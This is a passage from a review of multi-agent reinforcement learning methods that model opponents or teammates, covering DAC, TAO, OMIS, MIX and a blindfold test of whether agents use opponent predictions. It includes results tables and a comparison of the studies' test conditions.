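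The best window length changed with the penalty. A window of 10 transitions did best at penalties of 0.3 and 0.5, while 5 worked well at 1.0. Li and colleagues therefore tuned DAC's window length and number of contexts for each task. They tuned only one setting of hysteretic Q-learning and ran I2Q with its recommended settings, so some of DAC's lead may come from the extra tuning.

The comparison with independent Q-learning doesn't isolate the effect of the context labels either, because DAC also ranks actions by their best value over all contexts and explores differently. Hysteretic Q-learning is a closer control because it is optimistic but doesn't use contexts. DAC succeeded at a penalty of 1.0, where the hysteretic learners failed, and this is the best evidence that the contexts contribute something. Randomly reassigning the labels during training while keeping everything else the same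 would test this directly.

A more basic limit of these experiments is that DAC uses contexts to help it learn, but not to adapt to a partner after training. Once training ends, it ranks actions by their optimistic values, which do not depend on the current context. If a partner then changed its policy, DAC would keep the same action values, apart from anything its network's short-term memory picked up during the episode. Li and colleagues did not plant switches in any teammate's behaviour, and the only scheduled switches in their paper are changes of wind in a one-agent task. They also did not include a partner from outside the team or an agent that knows the context.

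### Opponents that were absent from training

Two methods from 2024 instead infer the opponent only at test time. Both use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The transformer takes a record of the opponent's recent behaviour as input and adapts to it without changing its weights.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, trained a network called TAO on stored games against five opponents. One part of the network turns an opponent's observations, actions and rewards into a numerical description. Another part uses this description to choose the agent's actions. In the test, the opponent changed its policy every 50 episodes for 2,500 episodes. Its policies came from the five training opponents, three new ones, or a mixture of both.

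They ran the test on a simple football game and on a task called Particleworld Adversary, in which three players move in a continuous space. These are the average returns for one division of the eight opponents into familiar and new:

| Agent | Football, familiar | Football, new | Particleworld, familiar | Particleworld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 105.6 | 109.5 |
| TAO without separate training of the description | 0.46 | 0.52 | 69.3 | 81.5 |
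| DRON-MoE, which uses hand-made features of the opponent | 0.15 | 0.38 | 94.2 | 20.5 |
| Prompt-DT, which reads only its own past games | 0.48 | 0.36 | 66.9 | −10.1 |

Prompt-DT matters most for fully decentralised learning because, like a fully decentralised agent, it has no record of what the opponent did. It nearly matched TAO against familiar football opponents, but lost points on average against new opponents in Particleworld. With a different split of the same Particleworld opponents into familiar and new, it scored about the same against the familiar ones (22.5) as against the new ones (25.0), so the poor result depends on which opponents are new.

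TAO appears to do slightly better against unfamiliar opponents than familiar ones. This is probably because some opponents are easier to beat than others, which Jing and colleagues mention when they compare the two divisions. Training a separate best response against each test opponent would show how much of the available reward TAO earned in each case.

They also removed each of the two training goals for the opponent's description. One rewards the network for imitating the opponent's actions, and the other for telling opponents apart. Performance fell more without the goal of telling opponents apart, so an agent may benefit more from knowing which opponent it faces than from predicting every move in detail.

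*Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* (Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OMIS, which adds planning. Its transformer predicts the opponent's next action, a good action for the agent, and the reward to expect. Before each move, OMIS uses these predictions to simulate a few steps ahead for every available action. This requires the rules of the environment, although a version that learned the rules from data still did better than no planning.

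The test lasted 1,200 episodes, with opponents switching every 20, in three environments: predator-prey, a foraging game, and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. OMIS earned more reward than all the other methods across different mixtures of familiar and new opponents. When Jing and colleagues varied the interval between switches from 2 to 20 episodes, OMIS did only slightly better with the longer intervals. Late detection therefore seems to reduce its reward very little when opponents change only between episodes.

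They also ran the prediction check. OMIS predicted the opponent's next action correctly this often:

| Environment | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 60.4% | 46.4% |
| Foraging | 63.1% | 56.3% |
| Overcooked | 79.8% | 64.4% |

Accuracy drops clearly against new opponents, by 7 to 15 percentage points, although Jing and colleagues describe the loss as not significant. The drop fits their proof that, under certain assumptions, the network without planning treats a new opponent as the most similar one from training. A contextual model with a fixed list of contexts does much the same.

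Planning with a wrong context can be worse than not planning. SP-MCTS, one of the rival methods, started from the same trained policy as OMIS and also planned ahead, but with a scripted opponent that did not adapt. In Overcooked and some of the predator-prey tests, it did worse than the trained policy alone.

The opponents in these two studies switched among fixed policies and did not learn during the test. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that OMIS may struggle against opponents that keep learning. *Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole teams whose members act on their own observations. There, the unknown is a new task that the team has a few episodes to learn, and no partner switches policy.

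### Whether the agent uses what it infers

Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study what an agent should infer about its opponents. Their method, MIX, trains four networks to predict the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, future states, and the agent's own future rewards. Another network learns how much weight to give each of the four. The agent needs the opponents' data only in training. At test time it uses only its own observations and actions.

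In each episode, MIX faced opponents drawn from a fixed set, who stayed the same throughout. This is the latent MDP setting, with no switches to detect. MIX matched or beat three other opponent-modelling methods in most tests of predator-prey, foraging and a simplified poker game, against both familiar and new opponents. It also did best in a football game against six players. Its lead tended to be larger when the opponents differed more from one another, as one would expect if its advantage comes from telling them apart. No single prediction target worked well in every game. Predicting the agent's own future rewards worked best in predator-prey and foraging but poorly in poker, where the opponent's hidden card matters more.

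Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also tested whether MIX's internal description identifies the opponent. They trained a simple classifier on 1,600 episodes to name the opponent from the description alone, then tested it on 400 others. It did well above chance in all three environments they tried. As a control, they applied the same classifier to an untrained network of the same design. The control stayed near chance in poker, but in predator-prey and foraging it recovered some information about the opponent, though less than the classifier did from MIX's descriptions. Beating chance is therefore weak evidence that training taught the network to recognise opponents, unless the classifier also does better than it would on an untrained network.

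A good description of the opponent doesn't help an agent that ignores it. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, AAMAS 2027) tests whether an agent uses the description it receives. Two players compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid and see only the cells near them. A transformer predicts where the opponent is heading and passes a map of likely destinations to the agent. After training, Petran and Edelkamp "blindfolded" the agent by replacing this map with zeros and measured how much its performance fell.

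They trained against an opponent that goes for the nearest food, then tested against two others without further training. One picks food at random, and the other tracks the learner to take its food. On the map with seven scattered pieces of food, an evenly matched player collects 3.5 on average. The table shows how many more pieces the agent collected than the same learner without a prediction of the opponent, averaged over three seeds. Players see two cells in each direction in thick fog and five in thin fog.

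| Opponent | Stable training, thick fog | The same, blindfolded | Unstable training, thin fog | The same, blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest food (used in training) | +0.64 | −0.47 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Random food | +0.31 | −0.37 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | +0.12 | −0.26 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

In the stable runs, the learning target used three steps of real rewards, and both agents learned well. The advantage of the agent with predictions disappeared with the blindfold, so it came from inferring the opponent's destination. In the unstable runs, the target used one step, and the agent without predictions ended at only 37% to 46% of the even score against its training opponent. Most of the advantage remained with the blindfold, so the predictions had made training more stable, but the agent mostly did not need them afterwards.

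DAC's lead over independent Q-learning could come from better information about its teammates or from more stable training, and only a check of this kind could distinguish the two explanations.

Petran and Edelkamp point out that the blindfold's all-zero map never occurs in training, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Replacing the map with one from another episode would reduce this problem, because the input would still look normal.

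They also found that the measured benefit of using contexts can depend on which agent without contexts is used for comparison. When both agents received a map of where food and the opponent were likely to be, the average advantage of the agent with contexts against the training opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 pieces of food in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. Most of the apparent benefit in thin fog had come from comparing it with an agent that lacked this information.

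The advantage was also small on a map with five central pieces of food whenever the simpler agent trained well, because losing one piece matters little when another is close by. In stable training, there was almost no advantage against the tracker, because its target depends on the learner's position, which the learner already knows.

In these studies, most of the agents that faced planted switches could see what their opponents did. The main exception is Prompt-DT, one of the methods that TAO outperformed. Fully decentralised learners, which have the most to gain from inferring contexts, remain largely untested with planted switches.

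| Study | When the opponents changed | New opponents in the test | What the agent saw of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR+ (Hernandez-Leal and colleagues) | Every 200 rounds | One strategy, in one test | Their moves |
| TSMG (DiGiovanni and Tewari) | Five times in 100,000 steps | None outside its family of policies | Their actions |
| DAC (Li and colleagues) | As they learned, during training | None | Nothing |
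| TAO (Jing and colleagues) | Every 50 episodes | Three of eight | Their observations, actions and rewards |
| OMIS (Jing and colleagues) | Every 2 to 20 episodes | From none to all | The full state and their actions |
| MIX (Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues) | Only between episodes, by a random draw | Yes, except in football | Only what its own observations showed |
| Destination maps (Petran and Edelkamp) | Never within a test | Two | Their position, when in view |
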